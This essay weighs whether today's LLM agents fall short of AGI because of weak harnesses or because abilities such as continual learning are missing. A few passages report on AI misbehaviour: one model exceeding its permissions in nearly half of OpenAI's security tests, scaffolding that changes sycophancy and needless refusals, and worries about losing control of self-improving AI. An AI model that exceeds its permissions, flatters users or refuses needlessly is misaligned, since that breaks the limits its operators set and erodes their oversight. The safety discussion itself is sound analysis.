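Henry Molaison, the patient known as "H.M.", developed amnesia after brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44, well above average. But *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* recounts that he could not recognize the hospital staff or remember what had happened that day. He could still learn new motor skills, and he learned the layout of his house by walking around it every day, whereas an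 LLM agent without notes does not retain even that much.

Notes help some amnesic patients a great deal. JC, who became amnesic at 20 after an aneurysm burst, had normal immediate recall but scored zero after a delay, according to *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning*. Over the next ten years he built a sophisticated system of memory aids that made up for many of his problems. H.M. apparently never used a diary or reminders, and *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* suggests that he may have found them hard to write and to understand later. *Rehabilitation in severe memory deficit* (Sousa, 2017) reports that another patient, VJA, still needed constant supervision after a rehabilitation program that included memory aids.

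These are only a few cases, but they suggest that notes are most useful to people who can judge what to write down and remember to look at it. The same should be true of agents. Unlike people, they can reread hundreds of pages in seconds, but more storage will not help much if a model has poor judgment about what to save.

The thought experiment supports both sides. Most people would still call H.M. intelligent, so anyone who denies that LLMs are generally intelligent only because they form no lasting memories should say the same about him. Hendrycks and colleagues could accept that, because H.M. would lose most of the 10 points for storing memories and so would not match a well-educated adult by their definition.

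Herd's own definition is just as strict. In *Real AGI*, he requires a system to reason, reflect on its own thinking, act autonomously and keep learning from experience. He argues that full generality implies all of these, because a system that cannot learn cannot think about topics that were not in its training. By this standard, LLMs are not AGI, and memory is part of intelligence. Herd agrees with the critics about what is missing but, unlike them, thinks it is relatively easy to add compared with developing the LLM.

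Some readers doubted this, and one argued that the connections between the parts would have to be learned instead of programmed, which would be a bottleneck. Herd admitted that he had found connecting such parts a nightmare in two earlier projects, but replied that LLMs make it easier because they are intelligent enough to control the other parts and use their output.

### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner called the removal of such obstacles "unhobbling". His simplest example is math, where early LLMs had to give the first answer that came up, like a person solving a hard problem without working anything out. People then found that models did much better when asked to reason step by step, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. He also cited results from METR, an organization that evaluates models, on a set of tasks for agents. The base model of GPT-4 scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored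 20%, and better tools, scaffolding and further training raised this to nearly 40%.

Aschenbrenner counts gains from both prompting and further training as unhobbling. If a model improves with a different prompt, the ability must already have been there, since nobody changed the model. Gains from training are harder to interpret, because the training may have brought out a hidden ability or taught the model a new one.

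A year earlier, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) had tried to put such improvements on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Suppose developers train a model with computing power *C*, and a technique such as web search then raises its score. If training a model to reach the higher score without the technique would take an estimated computing power *C′*, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

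For example, a model with 6 billion weights beat one with 175 billion at math word problems when a separately trained checker chose the best of its 100 attempts. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 26. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5. Any extra training typically used less than 1% of the computing power of the original training, although the math technique multiplied the computing power needed for each answer by about 200.

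These estimates are rough because they come from other researchers' experiments, which were not designed for this purpose. A technique can also get a high estimate just because more training would hardly have improved the score. The measure does not work for many agents, because no amount of training lets an LLM without tools browse the web or run code, so there is nothing to compare the agent with. The results are good evidence that changes after the main training can matter a lot, but they cannot show whether memory and tools are all that agents lack.

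### Is AGI latent in current models?

Worley blames harnesses for much of what models cannot do. In response, a reader of *AGI is Here* suggested more cautiously that AGI was not here yet but "latent", meaning that developers could build a good enough version by putting a sufficiently advanced harness around current models. Another reader thought that AI was one unhobbling away from AGI and that this would come within two years. This reader saw continual learning and staying coherent over long tasks as the remaining problems.

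The claim that AGI is latent is hard to test, because its defenders can blame any failure on the harness. The claim also means little if the harness does too much. A harness with enough handwritten rules for every job could make a weak model look competent, but much of the intelligence would then belong to the people who wrote the rules, as with the imaginary table that lists every possible conversation.

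Improving the harness probably has limits, too. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that changing the harness can improve an agent only so much while the model's weights stay fixed. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes that a few basic tools and a file of background notes bring rapid gains, after which additions to the harness mainly improve things like safety and ease of use. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, reports that past some point such additions make agents worse. Nobody knows whether current models could reach AGI within these limits.

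GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57% on the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close all the remaining gaps except the one in storing long-term memories. They think that one needs a breakthrough, but perhaps only on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% on it by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

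Some of their evidence does point to hidden ability. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a verbal description instead of the picture. This suggests that they could reason about the patterns but had trouble seeing them, although the description may also have made the puzzles easier by picking out what matters.

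Still, storing memories accounts for only 10 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. GPT-5 lost the others in areas such as vision, hearing and recalling facts without making them up. For those areas, the remedies Khoja and Hiscott propose mostly involve better models. Their analysis gives a reason to think AGI is near, but it doesn't show that existing models only need better harnesses.

### Why the obstacles are still there

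People have known about most of these obstacles for years, so if they were easy to remove, one might expect them to be gone by now. Someone replying to Herd made this point, saying it was unclear whether recreating the missing brain systems would take two years or two decades.

We can roughly check this against the obstacles Aschenbrenner listed in 2024. He wrote that models had no long-term memory, could not use a computer, mostly did not think before answering, could not work independently on a problem for a day, and lacked background on the user's company. Models now reason before they answer, use computers and work for hours at a time, but developers achieved much of this by training new models. Agents can also complete longer tasks than before, though *The Horizon Gap* notes that this is a trend across generations of models, not within one model. Long-term memory still consists mostly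 of notes. This record supports the view that progress would be fast more than the view that the models were already good enough.

A problem can go unsolved for a long time without being deep. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought the lack of continual learning might be a limitation that lasts until someone discovers a trick. Training models to reason was such a trick. Mowshowitz estimates that developers took about two years to have that idea and commit to it, but only about four months to make it work.

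Mowshowitz also quotes a different explanation for the delay from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought developers had not tried harder to make AI learn on the job because something else was usually the main problem. Software engineering agents, for example, typically failed because they were bad at acting as agents or were "generally dumb/confused". This would explain why developers delayed work on memory, but it contradicts the claim that the models of the time reasoned well enough. That claim is more plausible for today's models, at least in software, where agents have since become much better.

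The evidence from business is less encouraging. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), agents run a simulated company for 500 days. When the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested still ended with less cash than it started with. The shorter simulation should have helped a lot if memory were the main problem.

### Adoption lag

However capable an agent is, it is useful only to companies that adopt it. The best-known argument that adoption will be slow is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station. The big gains came only when factory owners redesigned their factories around it. They expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons, and especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

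Patel rejects this kind of explanation. He thinks large companies have not transformed their work with LLMs because the models lack basic abilities, and he dismisses adoption lag as an explanation, calling it "cope" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). In reply to an earlier version of his argument, Mowshowitz said that the LLMs of the time would transform the economy even if they never gained continual learning, because people would gradually reorganize work around what the models can do.

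He also points out that companies invest heavily in people. Many employees are not worth their pay for years, and American doctors go through four years of medical school and then a residency that hospitals need subsidies to provide. Hardly any company puts that much effort into making an AI system good at one job. Mowshowitz considers this reasonable while AI is improving so fast, so rapid progress may itself slow adoption. A software engineer commenting on the post added that many companies still cannot use a spreadsheet to work out when their warehouse will run out of parts.

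Missing abilities also account for some of the lag in adopting agents. Aschenbrenner expected that fitting early agents into a company would take a lot of tedious work, while a "drop-in remote worker" would need hardly any because it could join like a new employee. If a company has to change how it works to use an agent, that is partly because the agent cannot adapt to the company as a new employee would.

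Adoption lag explains well why companies don't use agents for work that agents can already do. It cannot explain why agents fail when people do use them, or why GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on a test of business workflows. Narayanan has discussed other possible causes too. For example, Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* covers whether training on data that is easy to collect, such as games, prepares AI for messier tasks such as booking flights.

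### Sudden gains without new training

If models are more capable than current agents make them look, better software could suddenly make AI much more capable, including at dangerous tasks. Davidson and colleagues conclude that people who test a model for dangerous abilities should give it the best tools and scaffolding and still treat the result as a minimum estimate of what it can do. They also suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level that worries them. Anthropic's 2023 policy did this by counting a model as passing a test task even if it succeeded only 10% of the time.

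Rules that apply only to large training runs would miss gains of this kind. Many organizations that can't afford to train a leading model can still write a harness, which doesn't take a huge number of chips. Davidson and colleagues therefore want regulation to cover improvements to finished models as well. Developers could help by monitoring how their customers use the models and blocking risky changes.

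A new harness can also change how safely a model behaves. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Scaffolding made some models more sycophantic and others less so, so a developer would have to test each combination of model and harness. The study did not cover more dangerous behavior, such as help with cyberattacks.

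*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proposes a limit on gains from software, but the limit applies only while the model's weights stay fixed. It does not cover systems like SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data and the software uses that data to update the model's weights.

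## The case that something essential to intelligence is missing

Notes, tools and better access help an agent only as far as the model can use them well. Several prominent critics think agents fail here because models lack an ability that ordinary people have, and that no harness can make up for this lack. They do not all name the same ability, but most have made predictions that we can compare with what the models of 2026 can do.

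### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so he gives a model little credit for the skills it already has. Afifi-Sabet recounts in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that in 2024 Chollet called LLMs a dead end on the way to AGI. He thought OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years because LLMs were drawing money away from other approaches.

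Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of small visual puzzles that people find easy. According to *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling*, he also did not expect bigger LLMs to solve it by themselves, though he called this an empirical question.

Within months, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on the test, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5%. Chollet called the result surprising and important and wrote that all intuition about AI would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024). A few weeks later, in another passage on Willison's blog, he explained that passing the test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", or some ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but not how close a system is to human intelligence.

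Chollet maintained his criticism of scaling. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes his view that the field is moving from ever-larger models to systems that adapt to new problems. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, wrote that large-scale pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of data, "has plateaued on true generalization". His distinction between larger models and adaptive systems is reasonable, but o3 was still an LLM. If further training could give an LLM some ability to adapt, LLMs were not quite the dead end he had described.

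His third test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. When it came out in early 2026, the best models scored below 1%. Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. His foundation, ARC Prize, expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more actions than a person. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that Astra typically needed fewer actions than a person.

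Chollet revised his forecast too. In a statement that a user quoted in a Hacker News thread begun by intenex, he said he had expected a leading model to take about a year to master the test. It took six months, and he warned that the speed of progress would surprise many people. His forecast was about one test, not about when AGI would arrive. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with him, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

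That caution is warranted because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. Action counts also measure only the experience a player needs within a game, while Chollet's definition takes into account what the player already knew. He complained that companies had tried to guess every possible ARC-AGI-2 task in advance and train on it, which he called "preemptive brute forcing" in an interview excerpted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. If OpenAI did something similar for ARC-AGI-3, Astra's low action counts are less impressive. Even so, Chollet's early doubts about whether LLMs could adapt to unfamiliar problems now look wrong, though it is still unclear whether they can learn most skills as efficiently as people do.

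### Learning on the job

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argued that people are valuable at work mainly because they get better at it, and less because of their raw intelligence. He had spent more than a hundred hours building LLM tools for jobs such as tidying up transcripts and choosing clips to post. These were short, language-only tasks, and he rated the models 5 out of 10 at them. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, but the models did not improve with practice.

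Patel compares correcting a model through its prompt to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. However good the notes become, no student will learn to play. The analogy works best for skills that people cannot put into words. It fits much office work less well, because a newcomer can learn a lot from written procedures.

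Ryan Greenblatt replied that the gap is a matter of degree. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. If he is right, they could catch up gradually, without anyone discovering a missing ingredient.

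Greenblatt also questioned Patel's use of the word "intelligence", since people often regard learning quickly on the job as part of it. The two can agree that a model learns poorly at work, but Greenblatt's usage makes it less intelligent for that reason, while Patel's allows a model to have plenty of raw intelligence even if it can't learn at work.

In his December essay, Patel pointed out that AI companies pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such things at work by themselves, and that AGI is not close if they won't, because people do not have to rehearse every program they might use. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this training to the building of expert systems, an older kind of AI for which companies paid specialists to turn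 their reasoning into rules. Today's specialists write examples instead, and Millidge infers that models still lack the core of learning that AGI must have.

One reply is that it is cheaper to train a skill once and copy it to every user. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. He describes a dinner attended by a biologist who had to judge whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that it would not be worthwhile for an AI lab to set up a training project for every such small task, especially when another biology lab prepares its slides differently.

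His dilemma is too stark, though, because a company might well pay for skills that earn money next year even if it expected models to teach themselves the year after. The spending is good evidence that models could not learn this way in 2025, which hardly anyone disputes, but much weaker evidence about how long that will remain true.

Patel also finds it very implausible that automated AI researchers could work out how to build AGI if they lack a child's basic learning abilities. But in 2026, models that form no lasting memories proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so a system evidently does not need to learn on the job to do some kinds of original research. This makes automated AI research of this kind more plausible, although research on learning is messier than mathematics because experiments take time and their results can be ambiguous.

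Patel argues that slow adoption cannot explain why companies use models so little. He borrows a point from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who reasons that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy right away, and that AGI could do whatever they do. Patel adds that an AI should be easier to bring into a company than a person. It could read all of the company's messages and files in minutes, and the company could copy a model that already worked well instead of risking a bad hire. If models were as capable as office workers, he thinks, companies would gladly spend trillions of dollars a year on them.

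This is a good argument that AGI would spread faster than electricity did, but it is less convincing as an argument against delays of a few years. Employers have long experience supervising people and know who is responsible when an employee makes a mistake. In the thread intenex started, commenters argued at length about who should pay if an agent deletes a company's website. Some companies would hesitate to use an agent because of that question, even if it were as capable as any employee.

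Most of Patel's predictions are about dates still in the future. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, and that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. That December he thought AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

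Patel also said he would bet against a forecast from two Anthropic researchers, who had told him they expected reliable computer-use agents, able to do someone's taxes on request, by the end of 2026. Astra's low score on business workflows suggests he was right, at least as of September.

### Working things out from nothing

More fundamentally, Byrnes doubts that LLMs can create whole new fields of knowledge as people did. People developed language, science and technology with nobody to copy, while LLMs learn from the results. On this view, LLMs may know every existing field and still need people whenever existing knowledge isn't enough.

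In his best-known illustration, from 2025, he wrote that no AI could come close to writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. If people were like current AIs, he suggested, they could do parts of this work, but other intelligent beings, perhaps angels, would repeatedly have to step in to assign tasks and keep the project on track.

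A reader called this an insane standard, because hardly any human could meet it. Byrnes replied that it was an example, not his definition of AGI. He had chosen it for people who look at models' exam results and cannot imagine what is left for AI to learn. That is fair, but the example still doesn't show anything that most people can do and models can't. The reader also pointed out that people vary widely in how well they figure things out. A genius might solve a differential equation after an explanation of basic calculus, but an average person would not.

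Byrnes's argument works better as a comparison of LLM agents with humanity than with one person. No individual invented physics, so a fair comparison would use a large group of agents working together for a long time without any new human writing to learn from.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 do not conclusively refute Byrnes, because people had already created the fields and stated the famous problems. In September, a commenter in the thread begun by intenex could think of theorems and counterexamples that AI had produced, but nothing comparable to a new definition. Within weeks, AI had proved much deeper theorems. Since hard proofs often require new concepts, it may soon be hard to argue that AI only answers questions within fields that people have built.

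### Templates and long chains of reasoning

Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, attributes LLMs' failures to how they approach problems. He thinks they have memorized a huge number of templates, each a typical problem with its solution. Given a new problem, an LLM finds the nearest template and fills in the details. People do this too, but they can also build a new mental model of the problem and keep adjusting it until it fits.

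He compares the difference to coloring in a shape. A person with a pencil can fill it in directly, while someone with a box of paper cutouts has to approximate it with a collage. With enough cutouts, the collage can come very close, but a complicated shape takes far more of them. By analogy, bigger models would look more and more capable without gaining the ability the pencil represents.

Ruthenis expected LLMs to be good at some tasks but bad at others that would be just as easy for anyone who could do the first ones. He also expected them to get lost in long tasks, because after many steps the situation no longer resembles anything they have memorized. Coding agents would break down once a program became complex enough, and agents playing games would get stuck in loops.

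He also disagreed with people who blame the harness, writing that if LLMs had any real generality, the crudest agent software of early 2023 would have brought it out. Later evidence counts against this argument. TNW reports that the same model did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with another, so a crude harness can hide much of what a model can do.

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (Sotala, 2025) collects failures that seem to fit the template theory. On a sliding puzzle with six pieces on nine squares, Claude 3.7 said it had double-checked its solution, but pieces vanished and reappeared partway through. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution and said it was the shortest, but an online solver found one with 15 moves. In a story about federal agents investigating a haunted hospital, Claude had them pose as health inspectors,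 even though they could have used their legal authority to enter. Claude apparently used undercover work because it is common in such stories, without considering whether it made sense.

Yet when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm. Given the actual puzzle in the next message, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. Sotala sees this as typical of models, which often know the right method but don't apply it unless prompted. This fits Seth Herd's comparison of LLMs to people with poor executive function. If a general reminder is enough, better software could supply it, although it would have to do so for problems that nobody anticipated.

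A reader tried the puzzle using only text, without drawing or pasting anything, and made many similar mistakes before finding the 15-move solution. Some of the models' trouble may therefore have come from not having a picture. The same reader reported that o3, a newer model than those Sotala tested, solved the puzzle by writing a search program. Another reader compared the failures to optical illusions, which fool people but don't show that they can't see. Sotala thought the failures were more central than that, but admitted this was an intuition from long use of LLMs.

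He has since made a bigger concession. When he published the post, he was about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture. After discussing it with readers, he lowered this to 30% at most. He had also said he would reconsider if scaling again improved generalization as fast as it once had.

Ruthenis made more specific forecasts, and some of them have failed. He predicted that reports of AI making discoveries by itself would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked, which is clearly wrong for mathematics. He did not expect AI to solve mathematics, but wrote that if it did, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might be invalid. AI has not solved all of mathematics, but it has come far closer than he expected, so by his own account the rest of his forecast is now in doubt.

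Astra's behavior in the ARC-AGI-3 games is even more direct evidence against the template theory. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the rules it discovered in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan several moves ahead. When it could run code, it also wrote programs for each game. In a maze with guards, for example, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added others for combat and for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. This looks very much like building a new model of an unfamiliar problem. Astra could be said to have a template for learning games in the same sense that people have one.

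The template theory holds up better for work that is hard to check. Ruthenis expected that training on problems with checkable answers would help little with other kinds of problems. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests of customer support and of reasoning about long documents. These results come from a single model and could have other explanations, but they are roughly what he would have predicted.

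### Do the critics name the same thing?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks LLMs amount to about a quarter of intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is far too complex for anyone to put enough knowledge into a model before release, so an agent has to keep learning about whichever part of the world it finds itself in. Sutton finds the phrase "continual learning" odd because, in his view, all learning is continual.

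Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet. Their brains replace something that had worked for decades. Sutton and Javed do not think that giving an LLM a few notes about a user comes close to this kind of learning.

They also think AI cannot form its own abstractions, learn a model of how the world works and plan with that model. Sutton said there were no examples of AI learning a model and then planning with it. Astra appears to be an example, since it did this in the ARC-AGI-3 games, using a notation it made up. But the games are tiny compared with the world Sutton has in mind, and Astra kept what it learned in its notes and working context, not in its weights.

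Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalize dramatically worse than people. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. Gary Marcus wants AI systems to have explicit models of the world and to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which works with rules and variables as a conventional program does. Hassabis has named continual learning, memory and long-term planning as missing.

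These lists only partly overlap. Patel, Sutton and Hassabis stress learning that continues after training. Chollet, Sutskever and Sotala are more concerned with how much a system can learn from little experience and how well it handles something new. These abilities are separate, since a system could remember everything but learn slowly, or learn a new game quickly but forget it when the session ends, as Astra would without saved notes. LeCun and Marcus want better internal models of the world, which might improve generalization but would not by themselves give a system lasting memory.

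The critics' case is weaker because they don't agree on a single missing ability. Either some of them are wrong about which one matters most, or several are missing. They also disagree about how hard the problem is. Networks lose old knowledge when they learn new things. Sutton calls this "totally curable", but Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch with different algorithms. If Javed is right, developers can't just add memory to an existing LLM, though the remedy may not be far off.

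### Do skeptics retreat after every success?

People often complain that skeptics find a new missing ingredient whenever AI acquires the old one. In *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, a forum user predicted that LLMs would start to score well on ARC-AGI-3, believers would announce that AGI was seconds away, and Chollet would say the companies had gamed the test and release ARC-AGI-4.

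Some of this came true, since models scored well and ARC Prize is now considering what its next tests should measure. But the foundation called Astra's results a major milestone, and Chollet admitted that progress had been faster than he anticipated. Both had also said when the test came out that mastering it would not prove AGI, so they did not raise the standard afterwards.

The way ARC Prize designs its tests can still mislead people. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so each new test will begin with low scores for as long as any such tasks exist. Those scores show a gap, but not that it is large or will last. The post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* took one such score as evidence that AGI was not close and expected ARC-AGI-3 to be a further reminder, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed low for only about six months.

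Patel admits to moving the goalposts and thinks it is partly justified. In 2020 he would have been certain that a model like Gemini 3, released in 2025, could automate half of knowledge work. It could not, so he concluded that intelligence and work involve more than he had realized. He now reserves the term AGI for systems that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He expects models to make significant progress on continual learning by 2030, and he expects to say then that they need something else.

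Changing one's mind after a failed prediction is reasonable, but if general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning all turned out not to be enough, we should not be very confident that continual learning is the essential thing. Patel's record is equally consistent with models lacking something central and with their having many ordinary shortcomings, none of which involves anything essential to intelligence.

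Sotala anticipated the complaint differently. He said it would not change his mind at all if later models passed every one of his examples, since developers could train them on exactly those tasks. That makes sense for any particular puzzle. On its own, this reasoning would make his view immune to evidence, but he also said that a return to rapid gains in generalization would change his mind.

In 2023 Ruthenis described a test in which an AI writing software would run into an unsolved mathematical problem, recognize it, derive the theory it needed and finish a working program. It would have to invent new concepts and build further ones from them. To pass, AI would have to do this kind of work routinely and in most fields, not just a few favorable ones. Someone objected that very few people could do it without help. Failing would therefore not show that AI lacks something ordinary people have,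 though passing would be strong evidence of general intelligence. AI can now do the mathematical part in many cases, so the main remaining question is whether it can do similar work across most fields.

### Would present models tell us how AGI will behave?

If the skeptics are right, studying today's models may reveal little about whether a real AGI would be safe. Ruthenis has argued this since 2023. He thinks AI will threaten humanity's survival once it can run an entire research project alone, which means noticing what it doesn't know, working out how to learn it, using the answer and moving on to the next problem. Such a system could start to improve AI, and people could lose control of it. With LLMs, he argued, people choose the direction and decide which results are worth keeping, so an LLM's good behavior is poor evidence about a system that doesn't need people. In 2025 he guessed that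 somebody would find a different approach to AI within about 5 to 15 years, and that by default everyone would die less than a year later.

Safety tests would also be less informative for an AI that kept learning at work. As Sutton points out in the interview with Sequoia Capital, developers correct an LLM's knowledge after its main training and then freeze the model. Customers therefore use a model with the same weights as the one the developers tested. An AI that kept learning might behave quite differently after a year. Patel expects such systems to combine what all their copies learn, which would make them far more capable but could spread a dangerous habit from one copy to the rest.

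Whether test results for today's models apply to AGI depends partly on how AGI is built. Even Ruthenis accepts that the new approach may be only a slight change to the design of LLMs, and Greenblatt expects existing methods to keep narrowing the gap. In either case, AGI would have a lot in common with today's models. Live Science reports that in OpenAI's security tests, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions in almost half of the cases, while Astra stayed within its limits in all of them. Astra's result is encouraging if AGI will be a more capable version of it, but if AGI rewrites its own weights as it learns, its developers would need evidence that it keeps to such limits both before and after learning.

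## How to tell a limitation from missing intelligence

When an agent repeats a mistake that its user corrected the day before, the problem could be its notes or an inability to learn, and the mistake alone doesn't show which. Psychologists have a similar problem with infants and animals, who may understand more than they can show. Psychologists use some methods that also work for machines.

### Competence and performance

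In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip. People also get lost in sentences with too many nested clauses because they run out of working memory, even though they know the grammar. But an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

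Babies apparently expect things to fall, even though they drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. When researchers put on a puppet show, infants stared longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating object surprised them. They may drop their toys only because they have poor motor control.

A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to talk, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn grammar was much better evidence than chimpanzees' failure to speak that they lack the capacity for language.

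Firestone was mainly interested in whether image-recognition programs see as people do, rather than whether they are intelligent. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to LLMs. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for success under ideal conditions, so that calling a machine competent does not imply that it knows things the way a person does. A student who cheats can pass an exam without competence, and an anxious student can fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf think LLM researchers watch for misleading successes much more than for misleading failures.

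A model can have an ability and still fail a test of it because the task also requires something else. For example, models often do worse when asked which of two sentences is grammatical than when researchers check which one the model assigns a higher probability. A model may also fail because it has too little computation. One experimental model at first chose "jars" for a sentence where "glow sticks" made sense, but got it right when researchers let it run more internal steps. One process inside a network can also interfere with another. Some small networks learned a general method for a type of addition but kept making mistakes until further training removed the answers they had memorized earlier.

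But if "ideal conditions" can include any amount of help, hardly any failure will count against a model.

### What it means for a model to be able to do something

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives a more precise account. Roughly, a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it tried. More exactly, a model *M* can do a task *X* if and only if there are some background conditions under which, across many instances of *X*, *M* reliably succeeds when the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at doing *X*.

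A model can "try" to do a task without wanting anything. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer of 57 is correct, but the model is following the instruction, not adding. To check, the user can change 23 to 24. A model that was adding would change its answer, but this one would still answer 57. A model that was adding should also give the same answer to "23 + 34" and "the sum of 23 and 34". Harding and Sharadin would ignore outputs that fail such checks and count how often the model succeeds on the rest.

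Harding and Sharadin use "model" to mean the weights and the design of the network, so the prompt and the harness are part of the background conditions. Success with one suitable harness is therefore enough to show that a model has an ability, no matter how many bad ones it fails with. This standard is generous, since nobody can try every harness. But they also say that a very complex harness should count as making a new model, and that further training always does. They admit that the line is largely a matter of convention. If a very small amount of training brings out an ability, they take this as indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

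### Four tests

These ideas suggest four tests, none of them conclusive by itself.

The removal test keeps the model's weights the same, removes one suspected obstacle and repeats the tasks. If the failures disappear, the obstacle was causing them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that many of the largest gains in reliability came from changes around the model, such as lasting memory and standard connections to tools, which suggests that the failures would often disappear. Researchers can separate the harness's effect from the model's by varying each independently on the same tasks, as *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does.

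If an agent still fails after people remove one obstacle, the failure is harder to interpret because another obstacle may be causing it. An agent with access to the accounting system might still pay the wrong invoice because nobody told it which invoices the company disputes. As with Nim, the failure is strong evidence of a missing ability only after people have removed the other likely causes.

The breadth test is to apply one remedy, unchanged, to many unrelated tasks that its developers did not have in mind. If it helps with most of them, it probably removed an obstacle, since it is unlikely to contain solutions to problems nobody foresaw. If every task needs its own remedy, developers are probably adding abilities one at a time. The evidence so far is mixed. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) found that fixing particular weaknesses in banking tasks had narrow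 effects that varied from case to case. But *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) found that strong models mostly stayed strong when the harness and the type of task changed, although their exact ranking shifted. This suggests that at least part of an agent's ability comes from the model and carries over to other harnesses and tasks.

The division-of-labor test checks whether the model or the added part is exercising a specific, named ability. One way to find out is to make the added part give a wrong answer and see whether the model notices. Another is to replace the model with a much weaker one. If the results hardly change, the added part must be supplying most of the ability. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) makes the related point that better planning software improves an agent but does not by itself show that the LLM has become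 more capable.

The parity test holds people and models to the same standard. If people fail under the same handicap as a model, the model's failure does not show that it lacks something people have. And if we credit people with an ability when they use an aid, we should also credit a model that uses the same aid in the same way.

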